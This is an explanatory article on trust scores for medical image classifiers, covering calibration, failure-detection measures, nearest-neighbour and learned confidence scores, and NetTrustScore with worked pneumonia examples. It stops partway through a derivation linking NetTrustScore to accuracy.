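# Trust scores for classifiers: how they are defined, whether they rise with accuracy, and how they are checked for clinical use

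## What a trust score for a classifier is meant to tell

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of categories. In medicine the input is often an image, and the categories are usually the presence or absence of a disease. A trust score is a number meant to measure how far people can rely on a classifier, or on one of its answers.

A trust score is meant to help someone decide whether to rely on a classifier's answer in a particular case. For example, a doctor in an emergency department might submit a chest X-ray to a model that checks for pneumonia and get the answer "no pneumonia". Test results may show that the model is right for most patients, but the doctor has to decide whether to act on its answer for one patient, whose true diagnosis nobody knows yet.

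### From an output to an answer

Most image classifiers are neural networks trained on large sets of labelled examples. The network's last layer produces one number per category, and the softmax function turns these numbers into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. For one X-ray, the result might be 0.08 for pneumonia and 0.92 for no pneumonia. A threshold then converts the output into an answer. If the threshold for pneumonia is 0.5, an output of 0.08 gives the answer "no pneumonia". The value that belongs to the answer, here 0.92, is the model's confidence. Although it has the form of a probability, a trained network is not guaranteed to be right 92 times in 100 when its confidence is 0.92 (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*).

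The threshold need not be 0.5. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Specialists often recommend advanced surgery when the estimate is 10% or higher. A surgeon who follows that rule accepts up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumour, so the threshold reflects a medical judgement about which mistake is worse. A threshold other than 0.5 also makes confidence harder to interpret. At a threshold of 0.10, an output of 0.20 leads to the answer "malignant" with a confidence of only 0.20. Some researchers instead use the distance between the output and the threshold, as *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026)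 does for chest X-rays.

### What the usual measures count

Suppose that researchers test the pneumonia model on 100 patients, 20 of whom have the disease (the numbers are invented).

| | Has pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers "pneumonia" | 16 | 8 | 24 |
| Model answers "no pneumonia" | 4 | 72 | 76 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of right answers, (16 + 72) / 100 = 88%, which is only 8 percentage points higher than a model would score by answering "no pneumonia" every time. Sensitivity is the share of sick patients whom the model finds, 16 / 20 = 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it clears, 72 / 80 = 90%. Precision is the share of "pneumonia" answers that are right, 16 / 24, or about 67%. Negative predictive value is the share of "no pneumonia" answers that are right, 72 / 76, or about 95%.

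A doctor can use precision and negative predictive value at the time of the prediction, because they are conditional on the model's answer. Sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the true diagnosis, which, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, the doctor does not yet know.

The AUC, or AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not use a threshold. The 20 sick and 80 healthy patients form 1,600 pairs of one sick and one healthy patient, and the AUROC is the share of pairs in which the sick patient has the higher output for pneumonia. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only the order of the outputs matters. ADNEX reached an AUROC of 0.91 on 894 women. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing all its probabilities by 100 would not change that figure, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for advanced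 surgery.

Something close to this happens in practice. Chapagai and colleagues trained two networks and set their thresholds on X-rays from one American hospital, then ran them on images from Stanford. One network still usually ranked images with edema (fluid in the lungs) above images without it, with an AUROC over 0.82. But at the old threshold it found only one of the 121 edema cases, a fall in sensitivity from 0.424 to 0.008 that the AUROC alone would not have revealed.

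All these measures describe a test set. The doctor with a "no pneumonia" answer can see from the table that about 95% of such answers were right, but that figure is the same for all 76 patients who received one. Four of them have pneumonia, and the doctor can't tell from the table which four.

### Calibration

A score for each answer could improve on the table in three ways. It could give a probability that is accurate for that kind of case, rank wrong answers below correct ones, or indicate when an image is unlike anything in the training data. People tend to expect all three from one number, but a score can do one without the others.

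Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that prove right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the cases:

ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

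In a simple version of the 100-patient example, the model attaches a confidence of 0.95 to 60 of its answers and 0.90 to the other 40. Of the 60, 57 are right, or 95%, so there is no gap. Of the 40, 31 are right, or 77.5%, a gap of 0.125. The ECE is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05. This figure alone does not show that all of the calibration error comes from the less confident group, which is why Valdenegro-Toro recommends that risk-averse users also look at the largest gap in any bin. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins.

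Medical statisticians more often check the predicted probability of disease than the confidence in the answer, but the logic is the same. In the ovarian data, there were 23% more malignant tumours than ADNEX's estimates implied, so its risk estimates were clearly too low even though its AUROC was 0.91.

Calibration also has a degenerate solution, which Valdenegro-Toro describes. The pneumonia model is right 88% of the time, so if it attached a confidence of 0.88 to every answer, its ECE would be zero. But the confidence would not help the doctor tell which patients' answers are more likely to be wrong.

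### Error ranking

Error ranking is how well a score places right answers above wrong ones, whatever its absolute values. Researchers measure it with the AUROC for failure detection, which is easily confused with the ordinary AUROC. The ordinary one compares sick patients with healthy patients, while this one compares right answers with wrong answers. It is the share of pairs in which the right answer has the higher score, with ties counting half. In the example there are 88 × 12 = 1,056 such pairs, and the two-level confidence ranks about 70% of them correctly by this count. The constant confidence of 0.88 ties every pair and gets 0.5, the value for a score that is pure noise.

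AUROCs can be modest in practice. Chapagai and colleagues measured how well distance from the threshold separated correct from false findings among those their two networks reported as present. At the hospital that had supplied the training images, the AUROCs were 0.646 and 0.660, meaning a correct finding scored higher than a false one only about two times in three.

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) uses a simulation to show that two models' confidence scores can rank cases identically but differ in calibration. The models give the same answers to 10,000 cases. The chance of a correct answer varies from case to case, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Model 1's confidence equals that chance. Model 2's confidence is 0.9 plus one tenth of that chance, so it always lies between 0.9 and 1.

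Model 1 had an ECE of 0.02, close to perfect. Model 2 had an ECE of 0.45 because its average confidence was about 0.95, while only about half of its answers were right. Both models had an AUROC of 0.82 for failure detection. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, and squeezing them into a narrow band at the top does not change that order.

How much this matters to a doctor depends on how the doctor uses the number. A doctor who reads Model 2's confidence of 0.93 as a probability will be badly misled, because the true chance of a right answer is 30%. A hospital that uses the number only to decide which cases need a second look loses nothing if it sets the cut-off to suit the model. For example, a cut-off of 0.98 on Model 2 selects the same cases as 0.80 on Model 1.

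Some popular calibration methods therefore cannot help find errors. Temperature scaling, the simplest of them, divides the network's raw outputs by a single constant before the softmax step. In a two-category task with a threshold of 0.5, this raises or lowers all the confidences together and leaves the patients in the same order. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, points out that any recalibration that preserves order leaves ranking errors unchanged.

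Even on real images, a trust score can become better calibrated while getting worse at ranking errors. *ShiftGuard* (2026) compares ways of combining several signals into one estimate of the chance of error. On 10,000 test images, combining three signals gave a slightly lower ECE than combining two (0.0192 against 0.0261) but ranked errors clearly worse. *ShiftGuard* draws little from the difference in ECE because it is small and the sample contains few errors. The loss in ranking is better supported.

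### Answering some cases and referring the rest

Error ranking is useful in selective classification, where the model classifies a case only when its score passes a cut-off, and a person handles the rest. Coverage is the share of cases the model classifies, and selective risk is its error rate on those cases.

If the pneumonia model answers only the 60 cases with a confidence of 0.95, its coverage is 60%. Three of those 60 answers are wrong, so its selective risk is 5%, down from 12% when it answers all 100. A radiologist reads the other 40 images, nine of which the model would have got wrong.

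Referring the less confident cases to radiologists can take a lot of their time. *MedJev* (2026) reports on a model that chooses among candidate answers for medical images. Its accuracy was 62.33% over all 36,286 test cases and 92.67% on the most confident 14.4%. A hospital that insisted on the higher accuracy would have to send more than 85% of the cases to clinicians.

Plotting selective risk against coverage gives a curve, and it is tempting to compare two scores by their curves. Bernhardt and colleagues warn against this when the underlying models differ in accuracy, because a model that makes fewer mistakes gets a lower curve even if its score is no better at finding them. A formula in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) shows how strong the effect can be. It concerns a summary measure, the AUGRC, which averages over all levels of coverage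 the share of cases that the model both answers and gets wrong. Lower is better:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC for failure detection) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ (1 − accuracy)²

The pneumonia model, with an accuracy of 0.88 and an AUROC for failure detection of 0.70, gets about 0.039. A rival with an accuracy of 0.95 and completely random confidences gets 0.025. The rival is the better choice for a hospital that wants few undetected errors overall, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to doubt. A reader can't see this from a single number that combines how often a model is right with how its confidence behaves, and any trust score that combines the two has the same problem.

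### Unfamiliar images

A softmax output has no value for "neither". If someone submits a knee X-ray to the pneumonia model, the network still produces two values that add up to 1, and one of them may be high. More realistic cases are an X-ray from an unfamiliar machine or one of a patient much younger than any in the training data.

Valdenegro-Toro illustrates the desired behaviour with a model trained to fit a wave-shaped curve from examples in a limited range. Outside that range, its uncertainty estimate rises as its predictions go wrong. Image classifiers are less dependable. When a network trained on handwritten digits was given pictures of clothing, its uncertainty was very low for some of them.

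Detecting unusual inputs is a different task from detecting errors. A classifier can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one in which the signs of disease are faint. Bernhardt and colleagues expect ordinary images to make up most of a deployed system's inputs, and their benchmark of nine scores did not support the idea that a method good at detecting unusual inputs must also be good at detecting errors.

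### One answer, a whole model, and the person who reads it

The phrase "trust score" covers two kinds of number. A score for one prediction, of which confidence is the simplest, is available as soon as the model has processed the image, before the true diagnosis is known. A score for a whole model requires a set of cases with known diagnoses. Accuracy, ECE and the AUROC for failure detection are all of this kind, and so is NetTrustScore, a single figure computed from a model's confidence on right and wrong answers. A score for a whole model can help a hospital choose between two products, but it is the same for every patient, so a doctor in the emergency department cannot use it to judge whether a particular answer is wrong.

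Neither kind measures trust in the everyday sense. *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) defines trust as a person's attitude towards a system, and trustworthiness as a property of the system that justifies that attitude. Trustworthiness influences trust but does not determine it, so people can trust a poor system or distrust a good one. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) also distinguishes trust from reliance, which is the behaviour of taking the system's advice. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. A doctor who accepts every answer from an 88% accurate model will usually be right, but is not judging which answers are correct.

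Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, connect the user's attitude more closely to the model's property. They imagine a model that is right half the time on a yes-or-no task, no better than chance. If its users discover that it is mostly right for one group of cases and mostly wrong for another, they can sensibly trust it on the first group, although its accuracy has not changed. On this view, trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones. Error ranking measures something close to this, but this view also requires that users have access to the pattern.

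Studies in hospitals rarely test that condition directly. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies of clinicians working with AI and found that 57 measured trust. Of those, 41 used clinicians' own reports, and only six used measures that compare trust or reliance with whether the AI was right. The reviewers caution that a rise in reported trust is not evidence that clinicians rely on a system when they should.

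Research groups working on chest X-rays have reported that they can raise a model's trust score by changing how they train it, with no loss of accuracy. For a doctor who sees "no pneumonia" on the screen, the question is whether a higher score means that the confidence shown beside the answer has become a more accurate probability or a better guide to which answers are wrong, and whether seeing that confidence would help a clinician make better decisions.

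## Scores for a single prediction

A classifier's confidence comes from the same calculation as its answer, so an X-ray that the model misclassifies can also get a high confidence score. Several research groups have looked for a better score using other evidence. Some compare the new case with labelled cases from the training data, and others train a second network to predict how well the first one will do.

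### The nearest-neighbour trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues proposed checking a classifier's answer against the most similar training cases in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier* (2018). To measure similarity, they treat each case as a point in a space with one dimension for each number that describes the case. These numbers may be laboratory results, the pixels of an image, or a network's features, which are values that an inner layer computes from the image. The score uses the classifier's answer but not its confidence, so it works for any type of classifier.

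The method begins by removing outliers from the training data, one class at a time. It finds the smallest sphere centered on each training point that contains k points of the same class. A large sphere means few points of that class lie nearby. The method drops the fraction α of points with the largest spheres and keeps the rest as the dense core of the class. Jiang and colleagues set k to 10 and chose α by trying several values on the training data.

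For a new case, the method measures the distance to the closest remaining point of each class and computes a ratio:

trust score = distance to the nearest other class / distance to the predicted class

Suppose the pneumonia model answers "no pneumonia" for a new X-ray. The closest pneumonia image is at a distance of 2 and the closest healthy image is at a distance of 4. The score is 2 / 4 = 0.5, which is a warning, because the X-ray resembles a pneumonia case more than a healthy one. If the distances were reversed, the score would be 4 / 2 = 2, which would support the model's answer. A score of 1 means the two classes are equally close. The score can only rank cases, because it has no upper limit and is not a probability. A doctor can't read a score of 2 as any particular chance that the answer is right.

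Removing outliers matters because a single wrong label can reverse the result. If the training data also contained a healthy image mislabelled as pneumonia at a distance of 1 from the X-ray with a score of 2, keeping that image would lower the score to 1 / 2 = 0.5. But the mislabelled image sits among healthy images, far from most others labelled pneumonia, so its sphere is large and the method will probably drop it.

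In medicine, the same step risks dropping a correctly labelled image of a rare form of pneumonia, because such an image may also have few close neighbours in its class. The method would then lack the one training case that could have triggered a warning for the next patient with that form.

The ratio also cancels out the overall distance, so distances of 200 and 400 give 0.5, just as 2 and 4 do. For an image very far from all the training data, such as a knee X-ray, the distances to the two classes can become almost equal, which pushes the score towards 1. An ordinary chest X-ray halfway between the classes also scores about 1, so the score alone can't distinguish an unfamiliar image from a borderline one. Jiang and colleagues suggest monitoring the scores over time for signs of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on, but this would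 rely on a change across many patients.

### What the theorem guarantees

Jiang and colleagues also proved a theorem relating their score to the best possible classifier, called Bayes-optimal, which picks the most probable class for each input. Nobody can build this classifier, because that would require knowing the true probabilities. Under the theorem's assumptions, the real classifier probably agrees with the Bayes-optimal one when the trust score is high and probably disagrees when it is low.

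The main assumption links distance to probability. If a case is closer to the dense core of one class than to that of another by a clear enough margin, the closer class must also be the more probable one. The size of the margin is γ, a number between 0 and 1. The guarantee then has two parts:

score < 1 − γ − e₁ → the classifier disagrees with the best possible one

1 / score < 1 − γ − e₂ → the classifier agrees with the best possible one

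The terms e₁ and e₂ allow for the error in locating the dense cores from a limited number of training cases, and they shrink as the training set grows. If γ is 0.2 and the training set is large enough that both terms are close to zero, scores below 0.8 indicate disagreement and scores above 1.25 indicate agreement. There is no guarantee for scores between 0.8 and 1.25.

A classifier can agree with the best possible classifier and still be wrong. Suppose that 100 patients have the same faint shadow on their X-rays, and that 30 of them have pneumonia. If nothing in the images separates the 30 from the other 70, the best possible classifier labels all 100 "no pneumonia" and misses 30 cases. A high trust score for these patients would mean only that the model had also chosen the more likely label. Jiang and colleagues say that their theorem covers cases where the classifier is "making an unreasonable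 decision", and they do not claim that it predicts errors in general. The theorem gives no guarantee when a disease and its absence look alike, which is when a doctor would most want a warning.

The guarantee also weakens as the number of dimensions grows. One part of the bound on the error in locating the dense cores is proportional to n^(−1/(2D)), where n is the number of training cases and D the number of dimensions. Halving that part takes 2^(2D) times as many cases, which is 16 times as many in two dimensions and about a million times as many in ten. An X-ray has many thousands of dimensions if each pixel counts as one. Jiang and colleagues prove a more favorable bound for data that lie on or near a surface with fewer dimensions, in which the dimension of the surface replaces D. Experiments would have to show how much this helps with real images.

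### The original experiments

Jiang and colleagues first tested the score on five small benchmark data sets from the UCI repository, a public collection. They trained a neural network, a random forest (a vote among many decision trees) and a logistic regression on each. They then counted how many answers were right among the cases above a given percentile of the score and, in a separate test, how many were wrong among the lowest-scoring cases.

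The trust score did better than the classifiers' own confidence in both tests. It also did better than a ratio of the distances to the closest and second-closest classes, which does not use the classifier's answer. So part of the gain came from comparing the neighbours with the classifier's answer, not only from measuring how close a case lies to the border between classes.

The trust score's advantage over confidence shrank, but did not disappear, as the classifier improved. Jiang and colleagues found this by training the same type of network for longer and longer on a data set of handwritten digits. The shrinking advantage matters for medicine because a hospital would normally be choosing a score for a model that is already fairly accurate.

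The results on larger image collections were weaker. Jiang and colleagues used networks with test accuracies of 99.07% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 95.45% on SVHN (house numbers), 93.56% on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in 10 classes) and 70.48% on CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes). They did not remove outliers, to save computing time, and reported that other values of α did not help. They concluded that the score may offer little or no improvement over confidence for high-dimensional data, and described the CIFAR-100 result as essentially negative.

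A researcher who uses the score with a neural network has to choose which layer supplies the features. Jiang and colleagues report that later layers, which have processed the image more, generally work better. On the image collections, they saw little difference among three versions, but all three came from the end of the network: the raw output before the softmax step, the layer before that output, with 128 or 512 values, and that same layer compressed to 20 values.

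Late layers are plausibly better than raw pixels for measuring distances between images, because training pushes these layers to separate the diagnoses, while pixel distances also reflect the patient's position and the image's exposure. But late features come from the classifier that the score is supposed to check. If the network misclassifies a faint pneumonia as a healthy lung, it may also place the image near those of healthy lungs, which would give the wrong prediction a high trust score.

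### Predicting the probability of the true class

Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence*, criticised the trust score for the computation needed to search large data sets and for its reliance on distances in high-dimensional spaces. Their method starts from the fact that a classifier gives a probability to every class, including the right one, and does not use neighbours.

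Suppose a model assigns an X-ray probabilities of 0.60 for no disease, 0.30 for pneumonia and 0.10 for tuberculosis, and the patient has pneumonia. The model's confidence is 0.60, the highest of the three values. The true-class probability is 0.30, the value for the correct diagnosis. The two numbers are equal when the model is right, and the true-class probability is lower when the model is wrong.

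In a model with K classes, if the true class has a probability above 1/2, no other class can have more, so the answer is right. If the true class has less than 1/K, some other class must have more than 1/K, so the answer is wrong. Between 1/K and 1/2, the answer could be right or wrong. This range disappears with two classes. With ten, it runs from 0.1 to 0.5, although Corbière and colleagues found very little overlap between right and wrong answers there in practice.

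These rules hold only if the model predicts its most probable class. With ADNEX's threshold of 0.10, a malignant tumour with an output of 0.20 is correctly classified as malignant, even though the true-class probability is far below 1/2. The rules are therefore not guaranteed to hold when a hospital sets its threshold on medical grounds.

A new patient's true class is unknown, so Corbière and colleagues train a second network, ConfidNet, to estimate the probability that the classifier assigned to that class. ConfidNet passes the features from the classifier's next-to-last layer through five layers of its own and produces a number between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between this number and the actual probability, which the researchers can compute because the training data are labelled. In a second stage, they adjust a copy of the classifier's earlier layers to the new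 task. The original classifier stays fixed throughout, so its predictions do not change.

Corbière and colleagues also tried training the second network on a simpler target, whether each answer was right or wrong, and got worse results on CIFAR-10. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve for errors, which is higher when more of the answers with low scores are wrong. It was 0.499 with the true-class probability as the target and 0.480 with right-or-wrong labels. They attribute the difference to the true-class probability carrying more information, since it separates a near miss from a gross mistake.

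That extra information is useful because errors are scarce. A network that fits its training set closely makes few mistakes on it, so ConfidNet has few errors to learn from. Data held out from training should contain a larger share of errors, but there is usually much less of it. When Corbière and colleagues trained ConfidNet on a held-out 10% of the data instead of the training set, the area fell from 0.573 to 0.334 for a simple network on MNIST. On CIFAR-100, where the classifier was right for 95.56% of training images but only 65.96% of held-out ones, the area hardly changed (0.737 and 0.739). A medical model is likely to have the same shortage of errors, since 1,000 held-out X-rays would contain only 50 at 95% accuracy.

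Corbière, Thome and colleagues (2020) repeated the main tests five times in *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models*. On CIFAR-10, the average AUROC for failure detection was 0.92 for ConfidNet, 0.91 for plain confidence and 0.88 for the nearest-neighbour trust score. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet reached 0.87 and the trust score 0.84. ConfidNet's lead over the trust score is much larger than the variation between runs, but its lead over plain confidence is small for the effort of training another network.

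Xiong, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Trust Together*, object that ConfidNet assumes an over-confident classifier, and that some classifiers are under-confident. An invented example with two classes shows why this could matter. A model attaches a confidence of 0.95 to one group of X-rays and is right for 80% of them. It attaches a confidence of only 0.60 to another group and is right for 85%. Training on squared differences pushes ConfidNet's output towards the average true-class probability of similar cases:

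- confidence 0.95, right 80% of the time: 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.77
- confidence 0.60, right 85% of the time: 0.85 × 0.60 + 0.15 × 0.40 = 0.57

Even a perfectly trained ConfidNet would score the second group lower, although the classifier is right about that group more often. ConfidNet estimates a number that depends on the classifier's own confidence and inherits any bias in that confidence. Neither output is the probability that the answer is right.

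Corbière and colleagues also tried a variant that avoids part of this problem by dividing the true-class probability by the confidence, so that every right answer has a target of exactly 1. In the example, the averages become about 0.81 and 0.95, which puts the groups in the correct order. But in their experiments, the variant did slightly worse than the original on CIFAR-10 (0.488 against 0.499) and slightly better on a set of road scenes (0.514 against 0.505), where every pixel counts as a case and there are far more errors to learn from.

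### Learning how much the neighbours should count

Xiong and colleagues also based their score on neighbouring training cases, but trained a small network to weight them. Their method, NeighborAgg, finds the K closest training cases in every class, whereas the trust score uses only one. It turns each distance d into a similarity, exp(−d), so a distance of 2 becomes 0.14 and a distance of 4 becomes 0.02. The network combines these similarities with the classifier's probabilities and produces a value between 0 and 1 for each class. The score is the value for the class the classifier chose.

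The small network learns its weights from a labelled validation set separate from the data used to train the classifier. The number of weights grows quickly with the number of classes. With 10 neighbours per class, the network needs 52 weights for a two-class pneumonia classifier, and a modest set of labelled X-rays could be enough to fit them. It would need about 169,000 for a classifier of 114 skin conditions.

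NeighborAgg's similarities depend on actual distances, so it handles images far from all the training data differently than the trust score does. For such an image, every similarity is practically zero, and the result depends almost entirely on the classifier's own output. That output can still be high, so NeighborAgg does not reliably flag these images either.

The learned weights show that NeighborAgg uses the two kinds of evidence as substitutes. On Landsat, a data set of satellite measurements, it gave the neighbours less weight for the classes where it gave the classifier's output more, with a correlation of −0.90 between the two sets of weights.

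On tabular data, Xiong and colleagues found that how much neighbours helped depended on both the classifier and the task. On a data set of 20,000 printed letters, each described by 16 numbers, the AUROC for detecting a logistic regression's failures was 0.96 with the trust score and 0.99 with NeighborAgg. For a small neural network, the figures were 0.89 and 0.95. On a two-class data set about credit-card default, the trust score reached only 0.60 for the neural network, and NeighborAgg reached 0.70. Customers who default may look much like customers who pay, in which case the classes overlap and neighbours add little information. Xiong and colleagues did not test that explanation, but many yes-or-no diagnoses could pose the same difficulty.

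On images, learning the weights helped little. NeighborAgg averaged 0.875 on CIFAR-10 and the trust score averaged 0.870, a gap smaller than the spread between runs, and both reached 0.964 on MNIST. The trust score, a simple ratio, achieved this without a validation set. It also beat plain confidence on CIFAR-10, whereas Corbière and colleagues found the reverse with a different network, so results for one model don't reliably predict results for another.

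Xiong and colleagues also compared NeighborAgg's score with the classifier's confidence. When the answer was right, the score was usually higher than the confidence if the neighbours were close and lower if they were far away. Most wrong answers also scored below their confidence, especially in dense regions. If a hospital referred low-scoring cases to a radiologist, patients with unusual anatomy would therefore be more likely to get a second reading, even when the model was right. The extra readings would take time, but that is probably better than failing to refer patients the model got wrong.

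A score can also use neighbours to check whether the model was right about similar past cases. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) describes such a score for random forests. It counts how often the forest misclassified the training cases nearest to the new one, using a measure of nearness derived from the forest itself. Each tree trains on only part of the data, so the forest can be tested fairly on each training case by using only the trees that did not train on it. This gives a realistic record of errors without a separate validation set, which is attractive for tables of laboratory results, but the method depends on the structure of a random forest.

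The model in *Conformal Prediction Sets with Improved Conditional Coverage using Trust Scores* (Kaur, Jordan and Alaa, 2025) gives a list of possible diagnoses instead of a single answer. The standard method makes these lists long enough to contain the right diagnosis in 90% of cases overall, but they omit it more often when the classifier is confident and wrong. Kaur and colleagues therefore adjust the length of each list using both the classifier's confidence and the original trust score.

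Kaur and colleagues tested their method on Fitzpatrick 17k, a collection of clinical photographs of 114 skin conditions. For the skin type with the worst results, 86% of the standard method's lists contained the right diagnosis, compared with 87% of theirs, a difference no larger than the standard error. The average list grew from 27 conditions to 30, and both are too long to help a doctor much. They caution that their method may not help where the trust score is a poor guide to how low the classifier ranked the true class.

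### What a hospital would need

The three main methods make different demands on whoever installs them.

| Score | Data to keep | Labels beyond the training set | Extra computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour trust score | Features and labels of the training cases | None | A neighbour search for every new case |
| ConfidNet | None once training ends | None if it learns from the training set | Training a second network and running it for every new case |
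| NeighborAgg | Features and labels of the training cases | A labelled validation set | Fitting the weights, then a neighbour search for every new case |

Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle for whole images. Xiong and colleagues took 46 seconds to find the neighbours of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images on an ordinary processor, about as long as a standard network took to classify them. The search took 14 seconds on a graphics processor. Storage is manageable too. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports that CANARY, a method that adds a neighbour distance to ordinary confidence, needs about 0.6 GB for more than a million photographs.

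The trust score needs far more computing resources when a model labels every pixel, as in outlining a tumour, because each pixel of each training image is then a possible neighbour. Corbière and colleagues could run it on road scenes only by sampling a small percentage of the pixels, and its AUROC for failure detection there was just 0.68.

Access is a harder problem, because all three methods normally use the network's inner features, and a hospital that buys a closed product may see only the answer and a probability. The trust score can use features from another network, but its quality then depends on how well those features separate the diagnoses. A neighbour-based score also requires the supplier to share data derived from other hospitals' patients or to run the search on its own servers. ConfidNet avoids this because it keeps no patient records after training, but someone with access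 to the classifier and to labelled images has to train it, and retrain it whenever an update changes the features.

A practical advantage of stored cases is that a hospital with a new X-ray machine can add images from it to the reference set without retraining the classifier, and the trust score will use them at once. Each added image needs a confirmed diagnosis, though, and the outlier step needs at least ten cases of every disease when k is 10. The hospital would also need its own labelled cases to choose a cut-off, because doctors can't tell from a trust score of 0.8 alone how many of the answers below that value are wrong.

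## Scores for a whole model, and what their formula rewards

Wong, Wang and Hryniowski proposed NetTrustScore, a single number for a whole model, in *How Much Can We Really Trust You?* (2020). They objected that the nearest-neighbour trust score takes a lot of computing and gives no overall assessment of a classifier, and they wanted a measure that is simple to compute and easy to interpret. The chest X-ray papers that report gains in trust use a version of NetTrustScore.

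### Confident errors and hesitant right answers

Wong and colleagues start from a thought experiment in which an oracle, who knows the right answer to every question, questions a person and notes how confident each reply is. They ask how much the oracle should trust someone who gives wrong answers with great confidence, or someone who gives right answers hesitantly. They assume that trust falls as confidence in a wrong answer rises, and as confidence in a right answer drops.

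They cite three psychology papers in support. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) describes two experiments in which an error in testimony damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. In *The benefits of knowing what you know (and what you don't)* (MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney, 2008), participants chose between two opposing witnesses to a car accident. Their choice depended on whether a witness's confidence matched how often that witness was right, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained it.

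In the third paper, *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019), participants assessed possible collaborators or advisers, some overconfident and some cautious, and then learned how well each had performed. Those who had expressed overconfidence in words now looked worse than the cautious ones. Those who had expressed it through tone and posture still looked better, unless the display was clearly tied to a claim that turned out false. A classifier's confidence is a number attached to a specific answer, so overconfidence expressed in words is probably the closer comparison.

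These findings support the assumption about confident errors better than the one about hesitant right answers. Tenney and colleagues found a general advantage for confident people before participants knew how anyone had performed, whereas the oracle knows from the start. Good calibration can also involve hesitating over right answers. A witness who is 70% sure of each of ten statements is well calibrated if seven of them are true. If people trust witnesses for their calibration, a formula based on these studies should give that witness a better score than one who is certain of all ten.

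### From one answer to a whole model

The basic quantity is question-answer trust, a score for one answer whose truth is known. If C is the model's confidence:

- right answer: question-answer trust = C^α
- wrong answer: question-answer trust = (1 − C)^β

The exponents α and β adjust the reward for confident right answers and the penalty for confident wrong ones. Wong and colleagues set both to 1 in their experiments. With these settings, if the pneumonia model answers "no pneumonia" with a confidence of 0.92, the answer scores 0.92 when the patient is healthy and 0.08 when the patient has pneumonia. A doctor can't compute this score for a new patient, because the calculation requires the true diagnosis.

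Wong and colleagues summarise these values at three levels of detail. The trust density is a smoothed curve that shows how the values are distributed for one category. The trust spectrum gives the average value for each category. NetTrustScore is the average over the spectrum, with each category weighted by how often it occurs. On a test set, this equals the plain average over all the cases.

The density can show differences that an average hides. Two of the networks that Wong and colleagues tested had almost the same average for the category "hammer", but one had many values near both ends of the scale, while the other had more in the middle. The first network was therefore more often confidently wrong about hammers.

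Hryniowski, Wang and Wong (2020), in *Where Does Trust Break Down?*, added a trust matrix, which gives the average question-answer trust for every pair of true category and model answer. A confusion matrix counts how often a model mistakes one category for another, and the trust matrix shows how confident the model was in those mistakes. For example, the network ResNet-50 was very confident when it mistook a switch for a street sign, but had little confidence when it mistook a water bottle for a laptop. Hryniowski and colleagues recommend collecting more data for mistakes made with high confidence, and suggest that a second classifier could help with those made with low confidence.

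The matrix needs a large test set. ResNet-50 gave about 610 wrong answers, spread over all the pairs of categories it confused, so some cells may depend on only one or two images. A cell's average doesn't show how often the mix-up occurred, so a reader needs the confusion matrix as well.

Anyone who uses the spectrum for a disease also needs to know how the researchers grouped the cases, because the grouping changes the result. Wong and colleagues define the density over all questions that receive a given answer, but they use the symbol for that answer to mean the true category as well. Hryniowski and colleagues group by the true category in their worked example. Suppose the pneumonia model from the 100-patient example gives every answer a confidence of 0.88. Among the 20 patients with pneumonia, 16 answers are right and 4 are wrong, so the average trust score is (16 × 0.88 + 4 × 0.12) /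 20 = 0.73. Among the 24 "pneumonia" answers, 16 are right and 8 are wrong, so the average is 0.63. The first average groups cases by true category, as sensitivity does, and the second groups them by answer, as precision does. The second is closer to what a doctor needs.

### The test on ImageNet

Wong and colleagues tested four well-known networks on 2,500 photographs from ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled images. They measured confidence as the softmax output for the chosen category. The table gives their results and adds a column for the difference between average confidence in right and wrong answers.

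| Network | Accuracy | Mean confidence when right | Mean confidence when wrong | Difference | NetTrustScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-V1 | 64.5% | 0.839 | 0.515 | 0.324 | 0.713 |
| ShuffleNet-V2 | 66.1% | 0.839 | 0.502 | 0.337 | 0.723 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 68.7% | 0.845 | 0.493 | 0.352 | 0.739 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 0.887 | 0.565 | 0.322 | 0.776 |

NetTrustScore puts the four networks in exactly the same order as accuracy does. A short derivation from the formula, which Wong and colleagues do not give, shows how closely the two are connected. When α and β are 1, the average over all answers splits into a part for right answers and a part for wrong ones:

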